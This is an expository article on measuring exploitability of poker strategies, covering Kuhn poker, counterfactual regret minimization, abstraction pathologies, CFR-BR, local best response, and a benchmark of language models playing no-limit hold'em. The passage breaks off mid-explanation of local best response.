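# Exploitability against bounded opponents in large imperfect-information games

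## Poker, strategies and the worst-case opponent

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of a strategy is the amount it loses, compared with perfect play, to the opponent who does best against it. Poker researchers use this measure heavily because match results only rank programs against one another. Computers can calculate it exactly for small games but not for no-limit Texas hold'em, so researchers use weaker standards there. They measure how much a limited opponent wins, such as one that looks only a little way ahead, or they ask whether anybody could notice the loss in a lifetime of play. Logicians use a similar standard in the theory of logical induction, where a reasoner's beliefs count as good when no trader with a realistic limit on computing time can make unlimited profit from them at limited risk.

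### Hidden cards and mixed strategies

Poker is a game of *imperfect information* because players cannot see each other's cards, whereas chess players can see the whole board. Game theorists draw such a game as a tree in which every node is a state of the game, every branch is a card or a player's action, and every end point has a payoff. An *information set* is a group of states that the player who has to act cannot tell apart, such as states that differ only in the opponent's cards. A *strategy* gives a probability for each available action at each of the player's information sets.

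Kuhn poker is a toy game with three cards. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card from a deck of jack, queen and king. There is one round of betting, which allows a single one-chip bet, and the higher card wins if nobody folds. A player with the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king, so those two states are in the same information set. The whole game has twelve information sets (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*).

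Chess has an optimal strategy that never randomises, but in a game with hidden information, a player may need to randomise to play optimally. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, draws it as a tree in which one player moves first and the other replies without seeing the move. Any fixed throw loses 1 every round to an opponent who knows it, but choosing each throw with probability one third loses nothing on average against any opponent. A strategy that randomises in this way is called a *mixed* strategy.

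In poker the same pressure produces bluffing. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker bets every king, checks every queen, and bets a jack with probability $q$. Her opponent holds the queen and faces a bet. Her card was equally likely to be the jack or the king before she bet, so by Bayes' rule it is now the king with probability $1/(1+q)$ and the jack with probability $q/(1+q)$. (Poker players call such a distribution over hidden hands a *range*.) Folding costs him one chip. Calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king, for an average of $(2q-2)/(1+q)$. The two options are equally good at $q = 1/3$. If she bluffs less often, he should fold every queen, which leaves her winning little with her kings, and if she bluffs more often, he should call with every queen and win chips from her jacks.

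### Exploitability defined

Write $u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ for player 1's average payoff when the two players use strategies $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. In a *zero-sum* game player 2 receives exactly the negative of it. A *best response* to $\sigma_1$ is an opponent strategy that leaves player 1 with as little as possible. By choosing well, player 1 can guarantee herself

$$v^* = \max_{\sigma_1}\min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

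John von Neumann proved in 1928 that player 2 can hold her to that same amount, so the order of maximization and minimization does not matter. The number $v^*$ is the *value* of the game. A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if each is a best response to the other. In general, playing an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player little, but in two-player zero-sum games the equilibrium strategies are exactly the ones that guarantee the value. A player who uses such strategies and alternates between the two seats cannot lose on average against any opponent.

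Exploitability is the shortfall from that guarantee:

$$\varepsilon(\sigma_1) = v^* - \min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

A rock-paper-scissors player throws rock half the time and paper half the time. On average, an opponent who always throws rock loses 1/2 per round against her, one who always throws scissors breaks even, and one who always throws paper wins 1/2. The best response is therefore to always throw paper. The game's value is 0 by symmetry, so her exploitability is 1/2. Her record would still look excellent if she had only played opponents who always throw rock or always throw scissors.

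The best response never needs to randomise. Once the opponent's strategy is fixed, the game becomes a one-player problem with chance events, which always has an optimal deterministic plan.

A full strategy for a game like poker covers both seats, and the usual measure is then *NashConv*, the sum of the two shortfalls. NashConv can be computed without solving the game, because the value to player 2 is the negative of the value to player 1. The two values cancel in the sum, leaving the total winnings of two best responders, one in each seat. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result exploitability, while Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, use "exploitability" as another name for NashConv itself. The exploitability reported for the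 same strategy can therefore differ by a factor of two. Poker results normally use the average over the seats. If the rock-and-paper player above uses her strategy in both seats, her NashConv is 1 and her average exploitability is 1/2.

Exploitability has known limitations. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as a program that resigns on move one, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. An unexploitable strategy can also win little from weak opponents. Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, for example, only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock. Exploitability measures how safe a strategy is, so a player who wants to win the most from weak opponents needs a different measure.

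### Two kinds of hold'em

Each hand of two-player ("heads-up") Texas hold'em begins with forced bets. One player posts the big blind and the other posts the small blind, which is half as much. They swap roles after each hand. Each player gets two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three public cards are then dealt, then a fourth, then a fifth, with a round of betting after each deal. On their turn, a player may fold and give up the pot, call to match the opponent's bet, or raise. If neither folds, the pot goes to the player who can make the better five-card hand from their two private cards and the five public ones. *Limit* hold'em fixes the size of every bet and allows at most four per round. *No-limit* hold'em lets players bet any amount from a minimum up to their whole stack.

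Researchers state results in mbb/g, thousandths of a big blind per game, where a game is a single hand. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb/g as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, an average of 750. A strategy exploitable for more than 750 mbb/g would therefore do better in the worst case by folding every hand. Professionals estimate that a strong player should win at least 50 mbb/g, according to Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*. Johanson also computed that, in limit hold'em, a player who calls every bet loses 1,163 mbb/g to a best response, and one who raises at every chance loses 3,698.

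The two games differ enormously in size. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) calculates the exact sizes of the versions played in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, a contest between programs that began in 2006. It counts each information set as one decision point. The last column gives the memory a standard solving algorithm would need after merging hands that differ only by a swap of suits; a yottabyte is about $10^{24}$ bytes.

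| Game | Decision points | Game states | Memory to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ | $3.16 \times 10^{17}$ | 523 terabytes |
| No-limit, 2009 (big blind 2 dollars, stacks 400) | $1.39 \times 10^{48}$ | $1.38 \times 10^{51}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ yottabytes |
| No-limit, 2007–08 (big blind 2 dollars, stacks 1,000) | $7.23 \times 10^{72}$ | $7.16 \times 10^{75}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{49}$ yottabytes |
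| No-limit, from 2010 (big blind 100 dollars, stacks 20,000) | $6.38 \times 10^{161}$ | $6.31 \times 10^{164}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{138}$ yottabytes |

In both the 2009 and 2010 games, a stack is worth 200 big blinds, so a human would play them in much the same way. The 2010 game is more than $10^{113}$ times larger only because players bet in whole dollars and have more dollars to choose from. Most of the extra decision points separate situations that hardly differ. Johanson saw little benefit in distinguishing a 99-dollar bet from a 101-dollar bet when the stack is 20,000 dollars.

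### How programs learn to play

Bot builders relied on that redundancy for years. They designed an *abstraction*, a smaller game that resembles hold'em, computed a near-equilibrium for it, and used the result to play the real game. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found that all three top no-limit entries in that year's competition used this method. The abstraction clusters hands of similar strength and prospects and treats each cluster as one hand. It also allows only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot.

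The solving step almost always uses *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which dates from 2007. Two copies of the program play each other over and over. After each round, the algorithm adds up the *regret* for every action, meaning how much more that action would have earned than what the program actually did. Next time, each action gets a probability in proportion to its positive regret:

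$$\text{probability of } a = \frac{\max(R(a),0)}{\sum_{b}\max(R(b),0)}.$$

Suppose a player throws rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, for a regret of 1, and scissors would have won, for a regret of 2. In the next round she chooses in proportion to these regrets, throwing paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Both players' strategies will fluctuate for a long time, but their *average* strategies settle down. If the players' total regrets after $T$ rounds are $R_1$ and $R_2$, neither can gain more than $(R_1+R_2)/T$ by deviating from the averages. With this rule, total regret grows only like the square root of $T$, so the possible gain shrinks towards zero.

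Poker has far too many complete strategies to store a regret for each. CFR instead tracks regret separately at each information set, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead there if the player were trying to reach it. A player's total regret is provably no larger than the sum of these local regrets, so reducing each local regret is enough to bring the total down. Memory grows in proportion to the number of information sets. Cepheus, the program that essentially solved limit hold'em in 2015, used a faster variant called CFR+.

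A strategy for the abstraction still has to cope with bets the abstraction does not contain. That is the job of *translation*, and *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) sets out one rule for it. Let the opponent bet a fraction $x$ of the pot, and let $A$ and $B$ be the nearest smaller and larger sizes in the abstraction. The bot treats the bet as $A$ with probability

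$$f(x) = \frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

and as $B$ otherwise. For a bet of 100 into a pot of 500, $x$ is 0.2. If the abstraction knows only a check ($A=0$) and a quarter-pot bet ($B=0.25$), the formula gives 1/6. So one time in six the bot carries on as if the opponent had checked, with 100 chips in the middle that its strategy takes no account of.

Later programs depend less on a fixed abstraction. DeepStack, which Schmid helped build, beat professionals at no-limit hold'em. It recomputes its strategy during the hand for the current situation.

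### Where the exact calculation stops

An equilibrium of the abstraction carries no guarantee for the real game, where the opponent may bet any amount and can tell apart hands that the abstraction has merged. Finding out for certain how exploitable the strategy is requires computing a best response in the full game. The computation is simple in outline. One pass down the tree uses the fixed strategy to work out how likely each hidden hand is at each point, and a pass back up picks the most profitable action at every information set. The downward pass is needed because poker has imperfect information. The opponent's earlier bets change the odds on what he holds, so the best reply depends on them as well as on what can happen next, whereas in chess it depends only on what can happen next.

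Equilibrium and exploitability are easy to compute exactly in Kuhn poker and the six-card game Leduc poker, which is why *AlphaExploitem* (2026) still relies on such games. In limit hold'em, a single walk through the game tree takes more than three years at three billion states a second. Johanson and his co-authors, using an older and larger count of the states, estimated ten years. In 2011 they reduced the computation to 76 processor-days, or about a day on 72 processors. Their program walks only the tree of public events and handles all of a player's possible private hands together, so it looks up each piece of the opponent's strategy once and reuses it. At the end of a hand, it sorts the holdings by strength instead of comparing every pair. It also merges deals that differ only in suit and splits the work into 24,570 independent pieces.

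Years of matches between poker programs had revealed very little about their worst-case losses. Seven programs from the 2010 limit competition lost between 135 and 422 mbb/g to a best response. The top-ranked one, Rockhopper, lost 300 mbb/g, yet it held a slight edge in direct play over the least exploitable of the seven. PULPO, which won the event that rewards total winnings, lost 399 mbb/g to a best response.

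Exact exploitability figures also let Johanson check whether better solutions of an abstraction make better poker strategies, and up to a point they do. Larger abstractions of limit hold'em gave steadily less exploitable strategies, although in toy games a strictly finer abstraction had sometimes made things worse. Running CFR for longer helped less reliably. In the two abstractions he tracked, exploitability kept falling inside the abstraction, and only the full best response showed that in the real game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. He compares this to overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data but gets worse on other data.

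No such check is available for no-limit hold'em. At three billion states a second, a pass over the competition version would take more than $10^{147}$ years, and shortcuts that save a factor of thousands would not make it feasible. This rules out only enumeration, and the best response to a simple enough strategy can be worked out with pencil and paper. Lisý and Bowling do this for a player who always calls. The best response is to wait for the last card, then bet everything whenever the chance of winning is above one half. With stacks of 200 big blinds, it wins about 50 big blinds a hand, or 50,000 mbb/g. A best response to a serious bot may also have a compact description, but nobody knows how to find one.

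Kubíček and colleagues, who trained a no-limit strategy on a single graphics processor, plot exploitability for their small games, but for full-size hold'em they report that the strategy plays on par with Slumbot, an improved version of the bot that won the 2018 competition. Besides head-to-head play, the other common test is local best response, an exploiter that looks one action ahead and gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

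## Exploitability when only some opponents are allowed

Matches between programs and tests with local best response have the same limitation: each tries a strategy against some opponents and leaves out the rest. Their results still fit on the scale of exploitability if the search for the worst opponent covers only a stated set. For a set $\Pi$ of opponent strategies, the *class-relative exploitability* of player 1's strategy is

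$$\varepsilon_\Pi(\sigma_1) = v^* - \min_{\sigma_2\in\Pi} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

As before, $v^*$ is the value of the game. If $\Pi$ contains every strategy, this is ordinary exploitability.

### What the definition implies

Adding opponents to the class never lowers the figure. If $\Pi$ is part of a larger class $\Pi'$, the opponent who does best in $\Pi$ is also available in $\Pi'$. The minimum over $\Pi'$ is therefore no higher than the minimum over $\Pi$, and

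$$\varepsilon_\Pi(\sigma_1) \le \varepsilon_{\Pi'}(\sigma_1).$$

Class-relative exploitability never exceeds full exploitability, because full exploitability considers every possible strategy. A limited exploiter's winnings are worth measuring because a best response would win at least as much. A result of zero winnings is much weaker evidence about full exploitability, since the best response may lie outside the class.

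The rock-paper-scissors player who mixes rock and paper equally has a class-relative exploitability of 0 if the class is {rock, scissors}, because her worst result is breaking even against scissors. Adding paper to the class raises it to 1/2, her full exploitability.

If the class is {rock} alone, the figure is −1/2, because she wins an average of 1/2 per round against rock. A negative figure means that every opponent in the class does worse against her than a perfect player would. The figure cannot be negative when the class includes an equilibrium strategy for the opponent, because such a strategy holds her to $v^*$ or less.

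Exploitability depends more on which opponents are in the class than on how many there are. An opponent who switches at random between rock and scissors earns an average of what the two throws earn, so adding every such mixture to {rock, scissors} makes the class infinite but leaves exploitability at 0. The class {paper} gives the full 1/2 with only one opponent.

Suppose the player knows her opponents will only throw rock or scissors. She can improve by throwing rock two thirds of the time and paper one third. She then wins 1/3 per round against either throw, and her class-relative exploitability falls from 0 to −1/3. But an opponent who always throws paper now wins 2/3 per round from her instead of 1/2, so she is more exploitable when opponents are unrestricted. Designers of poker programs have unintentionally produced the same effect.

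### Ways to limit the opponent

Researchers have limited the opponent in at least six ways.

| Limit | Opponents in the class |
|---|---|
| One fixed opponent | A single program, such as Cepheus |
| A shared abstraction | Every strategy that merges the same hands and uses the same bet sizes |
| Limited lookahead | Strategies that calculate only a little way ahead, as local best response does |
| A training budget | Strategies that a learning program can find with a fixed amount of practice against its target |
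| A number of observed games | Players who know only what they have seen in that many hands |
| Polynomial running time | Procedures whose running time grows no faster than some power of the input size, like the traders in logical induction |

With a fixed opponent or a shared abstraction, every strategy is tested against the same class of opponents. With a training budget, the exploiter trains a new opponent for each target strategy. That opponent's winnings are still a lower bound on the target's exploitability, but comparing two targets is riskier. The exploiter may have trained well against one and badly against the other, so the target that loses less may simply have been harder to learn against.

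Limiting the number of games an opponent can observe limits what it knows about the strategy it faces. Computing a best response requires every probability in that strategy, including those for situations that come up once in a million hands, but an opponent that can only play against the strategy has to infer them from the hands it sees. Ganzfried and Sandholm describe a program that does this in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*. It starts from a precomputed equilibrium strategy, adjusts it to fit the action frequencies it observes, and plays a best response to the resulting model, updating the model and the response during the match. The class of allowed opponents here contains learning procedures whose play changes from hand to hand, so the relevant payoff is an average over the match.

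It is uncertain how much less an exploiter wins in full-size poker when it does not know its opponent's whole strategy in advance. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) thought such an exploiter was unlikely to win even the 135 mbb/g that a best response wins against the least exploitable program of 2010.

### One fixed opponent

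When the class has one member and both programs play both seats equally often, the values of the two seats cancel, so class-relative exploitability is the average loss to that opponent. Every head-to-head result in poker is a measurement of this quantity.

Bowling and colleagues measured how much a decade of limit hold'em programs from the University of Alberta lost to Cepheus, whose exploitability is under 1 mbb/g. The programs included Hyperborean, the university's entry in the annual competition, and Polaris, which played against human professionals. To reduce the effect of luck, the programs played each deal twice, swapping seats so that each also played the other's cards. Most matches ran to a million deals. PsOpti4 was so slow that it played only 20,000, and computing its exploitability was impractical.

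| Program | Year | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 2003 | unknown | 74.9 ± 23.7 |
| Hyperborean | 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris | 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean | 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris | 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean | 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean | 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean | 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
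| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

Losses to Cepheus and exploitability mostly fall together, but Hyperborean 2009 is an exception. It lost 18.9 mbb/g to Cepheus, a little less than its 2008 predecessor's 22.5, while its exploitability rose from 266.8 to 440.8. The match results alone would have suggested an improvement. Its designers used *strategy grafting*, a method from *Strategy Grafting in Extensive Games* by Waugh, Bard and Bowling. Grafting solves an abstraction in separate fragments, which allows a much finer abstraction than would otherwise fit in memory. Bowling and colleagues attribute the better match result to the finer abstraction and the higher exploitability to solving the fragments separately, which gives no worst-case guarantee.

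The ratio between the two columns varies by program. Hyperborean 2009 was exploitable for 23 times what it lost to Cepheus, Hyperborean 2011 for 13 times, and CFR-BR for four times. The match losses are also hard to measure. Bowling and colleagues estimate that an ordinary match of 100,000 hands would have a 95% confidence interval of 31 mbb/g, which is more than any program in the table except PsOpti4 lost to Cepheus. Even with a million deals, the 3.6 mbb/g difference between the losses of Hyperborean 2008 and Hyperborean 2009 is about as large as its margin of error.

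Human professionals did not find these weaknesses either. Polaris narrowly beat them in 2008 even though it was exploitable for 235 mbb/g, nearly five times what a strong player hopes to win. Johanson, who worked on Polaris, later called it "shockingly exploitable by human standards".

Kuhn poker shows why a near-perfect opponent can win so little from a flawed strategy. At equilibrium, the second player calls a bet with the queen one time in three and always calls with the king. Consider the first player holding the jack. If she checks, she loses one chip. If she bluffs, she meets the king half the time and loses two chips. The other half of the time she meets the queen, which calls with probability 1/3 and costs her two chips, or folds and gives her one. Her average is

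$$\tfrac12(-2) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac13(-2) + \tfrac23(1)\right) = -1.$$

Against this opponent, she loses the same amount on average whether she bluffs with a jack or checks it. If the rest of her play is optimal, she can therefore bluff with every jack and lose nothing extra, although the correct rate is one in three. An opponent who called with every queen would win an extra 2/9 of a chip per game from her.

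The same limitation affects a recent test of language models. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), models played no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that approximates an equilibrium. Each model played 5,000 hands with stacks of 200 big blinds. It read the history of each hand as text and had no calculator or other tools. The results below date from March 2026 and are statistically adjusted for luck. The figures here are ten times the originals, which are in big blinds per hundred hands. The margins are standard deviations.

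| Player | Loss to GTO Wizard AI (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | 160 ± 30 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | 178 ± 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 ± 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 308 ± 45 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | 600 ± 151 |
| Always fold | 646 ± 33 |
| GPT-4 | 1,362 ± 256 |
| Always check or call | 2,411 ± 262 |
| Always all-in | 3,806 ± 43 |

Provost and colleagues divide mistakes into two kinds. The first is taking an action that perfect play never uses, which loses money even against a perfect opponent. The second is choosing among the right actions with the wrong frequencies, like the Kuhn player who bluffs too often. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so the benchmark penalises wrong actions but not wrong frequencies. In rock-paper-scissors it would detect no mistakes, because every throw earns 0 on average against an opponent who plays each throw equally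 often.

This matters for language models because their play is so regular. After an opening raise, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else, so an observant opponent could infer from a re-raise that it held one of those hands. According to Provost and colleagues, the models seem to reason about the one hand they hold and ignore the range of hands they might have held. GPT-5.3 also misread about 2% of its hands, mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit or the reverse.

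On the same scale, GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, a former competition champion, by 194 ± 41 mbb/g over 150,000 hands in 2022, so GPT-5.3 did about as well against GTO Wizard AI as Slumbot did. That comparison covers only one opponent. Provost and colleagues expect the language models to be highly exploitable, but the benchmark has no exploiter to test this.

Two of the simple players show how much less a player can lose to one opponent than to a best response. A player who always folds loses 750 mbb/g to a best response, and lost most of that, 646, to GTO Wizard AI. A player who always checks or calls loses about 50,000 mbb/g to a best response with these stacks, as Lisý and Bowling calculated, but lost 2,411 to GTO Wizard AI. That is less than a twentieth as much, because a near-equilibrium strategy bluffs and sizes its bets as if the other player might fold.

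### Opponents who share the abstraction

An abstraction gives a much larger class of opponents than a single program does, because the class includes every strategy that respects the abstraction, even those nobody has written down. An equilibrium of the abstract game has zero class-relative exploitability against this class, averaged over both seats. This guarantee does not cover opponents in the real game whose strategies don't respect the abstraction.

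Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* that a finer abstraction can yield a more exploitable strategy. Designers had long assumed that the strategy would be safer because a finer abstraction is closer to the real game. In the paper's smallest example, a row player picks A or B while a column player picks one of four columns. The entries are the row player's winnings.

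| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Let $p$ be the probability that she plays B. She then earns 7 against column a, $2+8p$ against b, $8-3p$ against c and $6p$ against d. In the full game, her lowest payoff comes from c or d, so she does best by making those two payoffs equal, at $p = 8/9$. This guarantees her $16/3$, or about 5.33.

If an abstraction removes c and d, every $p$ of at least 5/8 guarantees her 7 in the smaller game and is therefore an equilibrium strategy there. One of these strategies, $p = 8/9$, is also optimal in the full game, but a solver may return any of them. The worst, $p = 5/8$, earns only 3.75 when the opponent can play d, so its exploitability in the full game is 1.58. Relative to the class {a, b}, all of these strategies have an exploitability of −1.67, because the 7 they guarantee exceeds the full game's value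 by 1.67.

Restoring column c brings the abstraction closer to the real game. The only equilibrium strategy is now $p = 6/11$, where b and c both give her an expected payoff of about 6.36. Against d she earns only 3.27, so her exploitability is 2.06, higher than that of any equilibrium strategy of the coarser game. This happens because c gives her a low payoff when she plays B, which pushes her towards A, and the abstraction still omits d, the column that gives her a low payoff when she plays A.

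Giving the player herself more options can also increase her exploitability. Suppose she may only play B and the opponent may only play c. She earns 5 in this small game and at least 5 in the full game, so her exploitability is 0.33. If she may also play A, she will always play it, because A earns 8 against c. In the full game, the opponent answers with d and she gets nothing, so her exploitability is 5.33. As with the two-thirds-rock player, her strategy exploits a weakness that only the restricted opponent has.

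Waugh and colleagues found the same effects in Leduc poker without building abstractions to produce them. Leduc uses two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one private card, and one public card follows. The card abstractions all reduced the public card to whether it paired the player's private card. The equilibrium strategy the solver found was exploitable for 272 thousandths of a bet per hand when neither player could tell a private jack from a queen, and for 360 when both could tell all three ranks apart. In a no-limit version, exploitability was 238 when the only bet allowed was all-in and 373 when both players could also make a pot-sized bet.

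An unlucky choice among equilibria could explain some of this, since a solver stops at whichever one it reaches. To check, Waugh and colleagues computed the least exploitable equilibrium strategy for each card abstraction. The finer abstraction's strategy was still exploitable for 358, compared with 272 for the coarser abstraction's.

Weakening the opponent during solving often did more harm than weakening the player. In one test, the player saw everything, but her opponent could not see his private card until the public card arrived. The solver's strategy for her was exploitable for 460. When the restriction applied to her instead, her strategy was exploitable for only 219. *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2014) notes that such reversals cannot occur when there is only one decision-maker.

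Waugh and colleagues proved that refining a player's abstraction never makes the resulting strategy more exploitable if the opponent is left unabstracted. Solving such a game finds the strategy within the player's abstraction that does best against its worst possible opponent. A finer abstraction keeps every strategy the coarser one allowed and adds more, so its best strategy is at least as good. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) proves the same property for abstractions that group a player's private signals, again with the opponent's options held fixed.

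### Overfitting in limit hold'em

Nobody knew whether full-size poker had these problems until 2011, when Johanson, Waugh and their colleagues made it practical to compute exact best responses to limit hold'em strategies. The largest speedup came from looking up each of the opponent's probabilities once and reusing it for all the hands (up to 1,326) a player might hold. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the program about 110 times faster.

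Sorting the holdings by strength made the comparison at the end of a hand 7.7 times faster. Because the two players cannot hold the same card, the program subtracts from the totals the opponent's holdings that contain either of the player's cards, then adds back the one holding that contains both, which it has subtracted twice. Merging deals that differ only in suit shrank the tree of public events by a further factor of 21.5.

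Johanson and colleagues tried four ways of grouping hands, and larger abstractions gave steady gains with all four. The reversals seen in Leduc therefore seem uncommon in the abstractions that limit hold'em programs used, although nothing rules them out.

Overfitting from longer CFR runs was a more regular problem. Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) measured it in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, using the ten-bucket abstraction that Hyperborean used in 2007. (A bucket is a group of hands the strategy treats as one.) Real exploitability fell to 277 mbb/g in the first 45 minutes and then climbed to 305. In a 9,000-bucket abstraction of almost the same overall size, it fell to 241 within an hour and then rose to 289. CFR probably improved the strategy early on by removing mistakes that any opponent could exploit. Later, it was fitting the strategy ever more closely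 to opponents limited to the same abstraction.

An experiment with deliberately altered payoffs is consistent with this. Some of the strategies in Polaris came from solving games whose payoffs differed slightly from those of real poker, to make the program more aggressive. One came from a game in which the winner of every pot received a 7% bonus. In the real game, this strategy was exploitable for 227 mbb/g, compared with 235 for an unmodified solution of the same abstraction. Johanson and colleagues called the result surprising and suggested that the altered payoffs may have masked some of the abstraction's errors, but left the question for further study.

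### Solving against an unrestricted opponent

The safe refinement that Waugh and colleagues identified suggests that abstracting the player but not the opponent would prevent both pathologies and overfitting. In limit hold'em, CFR would need 140 terabytes of memory to store an unabstracted opponent. The 2012 paper by Johanson and colleagues introduced CFR-BR, which avoids this memory requirement by replacing the opponent's learning with best responses.

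Ordinary CFR works because both players' average regrets shrink towards zero. In CFR-BR, the opponent instead plays a best response to the player's current strategy in every round. He cannot have positive regret, since no single fixed strategy could have earned more in total than best responding in every round. CFR reduces the player's average regret as usual, so her average strategy approaches the least exploitable strategy that her abstraction can express.

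Computing a full best response takes 76 processor-days, far too long to repeat in every iteration. CFR-BR therefore splits the game in two. In the early betting rounds, called the *trunk*, the opponent learns by CFR without abstraction. In each iteration, the program deals one random set of public cards, computes the opponent's best response for play after the trunk, updates both players' strategies, and then discards that best response. When the trunk covers two of the four betting rounds, the unrestricted opponent takes about one gigabyte of memory on a 48-core machine.

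Johanson and colleagues first tested the method on a two-round version of hold'em, small enough for CFR to handle an unabstracted opponent directly. When both players used a five-bucket abstraction, ordinary CFR produced a strategy exploitable for 144 mbb/g. Removing the opponent's abstraction reduced this to 81 mbb/g, and CFR-BR reached the same figure. The five-bucket abstraction could therefore represent the better strategy, but CFR did not find it when training against an equally restricted opponent.

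In full limit hold'em, CFR-BR cut exploitability from 305 to 93 mbb/g in the ten-bucket abstraction and from 289 to 61 in the 9,000-bucket one. A two-bucket strategy, small enough to fit on a floppy disk, had an exploitability of 218 mbb/g, lower than five of the seven 2010 competition programs with exact figures. In the abstraction used for Hyperborean 2011, about a hundred times larger than the ten-bucket one, the 2012 paper reports a drop from 104 to 41. The computation continued after the paper was submitted, and the table of Alberta's programs shows the later figures of 106.0 and 37.1.

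CFR-BR also made it easier to evaluate an abstraction. Ordinary CFR may reach a more or a less exploitable equilibrium of the abstract game, so its exploitability depends on both the abstraction and luck. CFR-BR converges to the lowest exploitability that the abstraction allows. With CFR-BR, three ten-bucket abstractions of the same size, which differed only in how they measured hand strength, reached exploitabilities between 87 and 107 mbb/g.

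CFR-BR's less exploitable strategies did not win more matches. In the ten-bucket and 9,000-bucket abstractions, they lost between 17 and 26 mbb/g to the ordinary CFR strategies. Some loss was expected, because an equilibrium of the abstract game cannot lose on average to any strategy in that game. But CFR-BR's strategies also lost more to Hyperborean 2011, whose abstraction was far finer, than the CFR strategies did. Against Cepheus, a near-perfect opponent, the CFR-BR program in the table lost 9.2 mbb/g and Hyperborean 2011 lost 8.0. That difference is well within the margin of error, even though the CFR-BR program was nearly two thirds less exploitable.

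Researchers still test an abstraction with an exact best response when they can compute one. *Abstraction Agent* (2026), for example, scores ways of grouping hands by the exploitability of the resulting strategy in the unabstracted game. Neither this test nor CFR-BR, which needs exact best responses in large parts of the real game, is feasible in full no-limit hold'em. An exploiter for no-limit programs therefore has to play something weaker than the best response, while still using bets and distinctions between hands that its target's abstraction leaves out.

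## Local best response and the losses it found in poker bots

Local best response (LBR) is an exploiter of this kind. Lisý and Bowling introduced it in 2016 for no-limit hold'em, and Kubíček and colleagues used it in 2026 to track a strategy's progress during training. LBR plays ordinary hands against a bot and can look up anything in the bot's strategy. Each time it has to act, it estimates what its options are worth against that strategy and takes the best one, rather than preparing a counter-strategy in advance.

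### How LBR chooses an action

At the start of a hand, LBR treats every pair of cards the bot could hold as equally likely. A deck contains 1,326 two-card hands, and 1,225 of them remain possible once LBR has its own two cards. After that, every action by the bot changes the odds. Let $s$ be the public state, meaning the public cards and the betting so far, and let $\sigma(s,h,a)$ be the probability that the bot takes action $a$ there with hand $h$. When the bot does take action $a$, LBR updates the bot's range $\pi$ by Bayes' rule:

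$$\pi(h) \leftarrow \frac{\pi(h)\,\sigma(s,h,a)}{\sum_{h'}\pi(h')\,\sigma(s,h',a)}.$$

Suppose the bot's range contains only two equally likely hands, and it bets the stronger one 90% of the time and the weaker one 30% of the time. If it bets, the probability that it holds the stronger hand is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. The update is exact because LBR reads the betting probabilities from the bot's strategy instead of estimating them from past play. LBR also uses no abstraction, so it distinguishes hands that the bot's own strategy treats as identical.

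Next, LBR computes $w$, its chance of having the better hand at the end if nobody bets or folds again. For every possible set of remaining public cards, it compares its hand with every hand in the bot's range.

Folding counts as 0, since the chips LBR has already put in are gone either way. If the pot is $P$ and LBR has to add $c$ chips to stay in, calling is worth

$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)c.$$

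When there is nothing to call, this is the value of checking, $wP$. If the bot has just bet 10 chips into a pot of 10, then $P$ is 20 and $c$ is 10, so LBR should call rather than fold whenever $w$ is above one third.

A bet or raise takes more work because the bot may fold. For a raise of $a$ chips, LBR looks up how often the bot would fold each hand in its range. Averaging over the range gives $f$, the chance of a fold. LBR then multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the bot does not fold it, rescales, and computes a new winning chance $w'$ against this narrower range. The raise is worth

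$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\bigl(w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\bigr).$$

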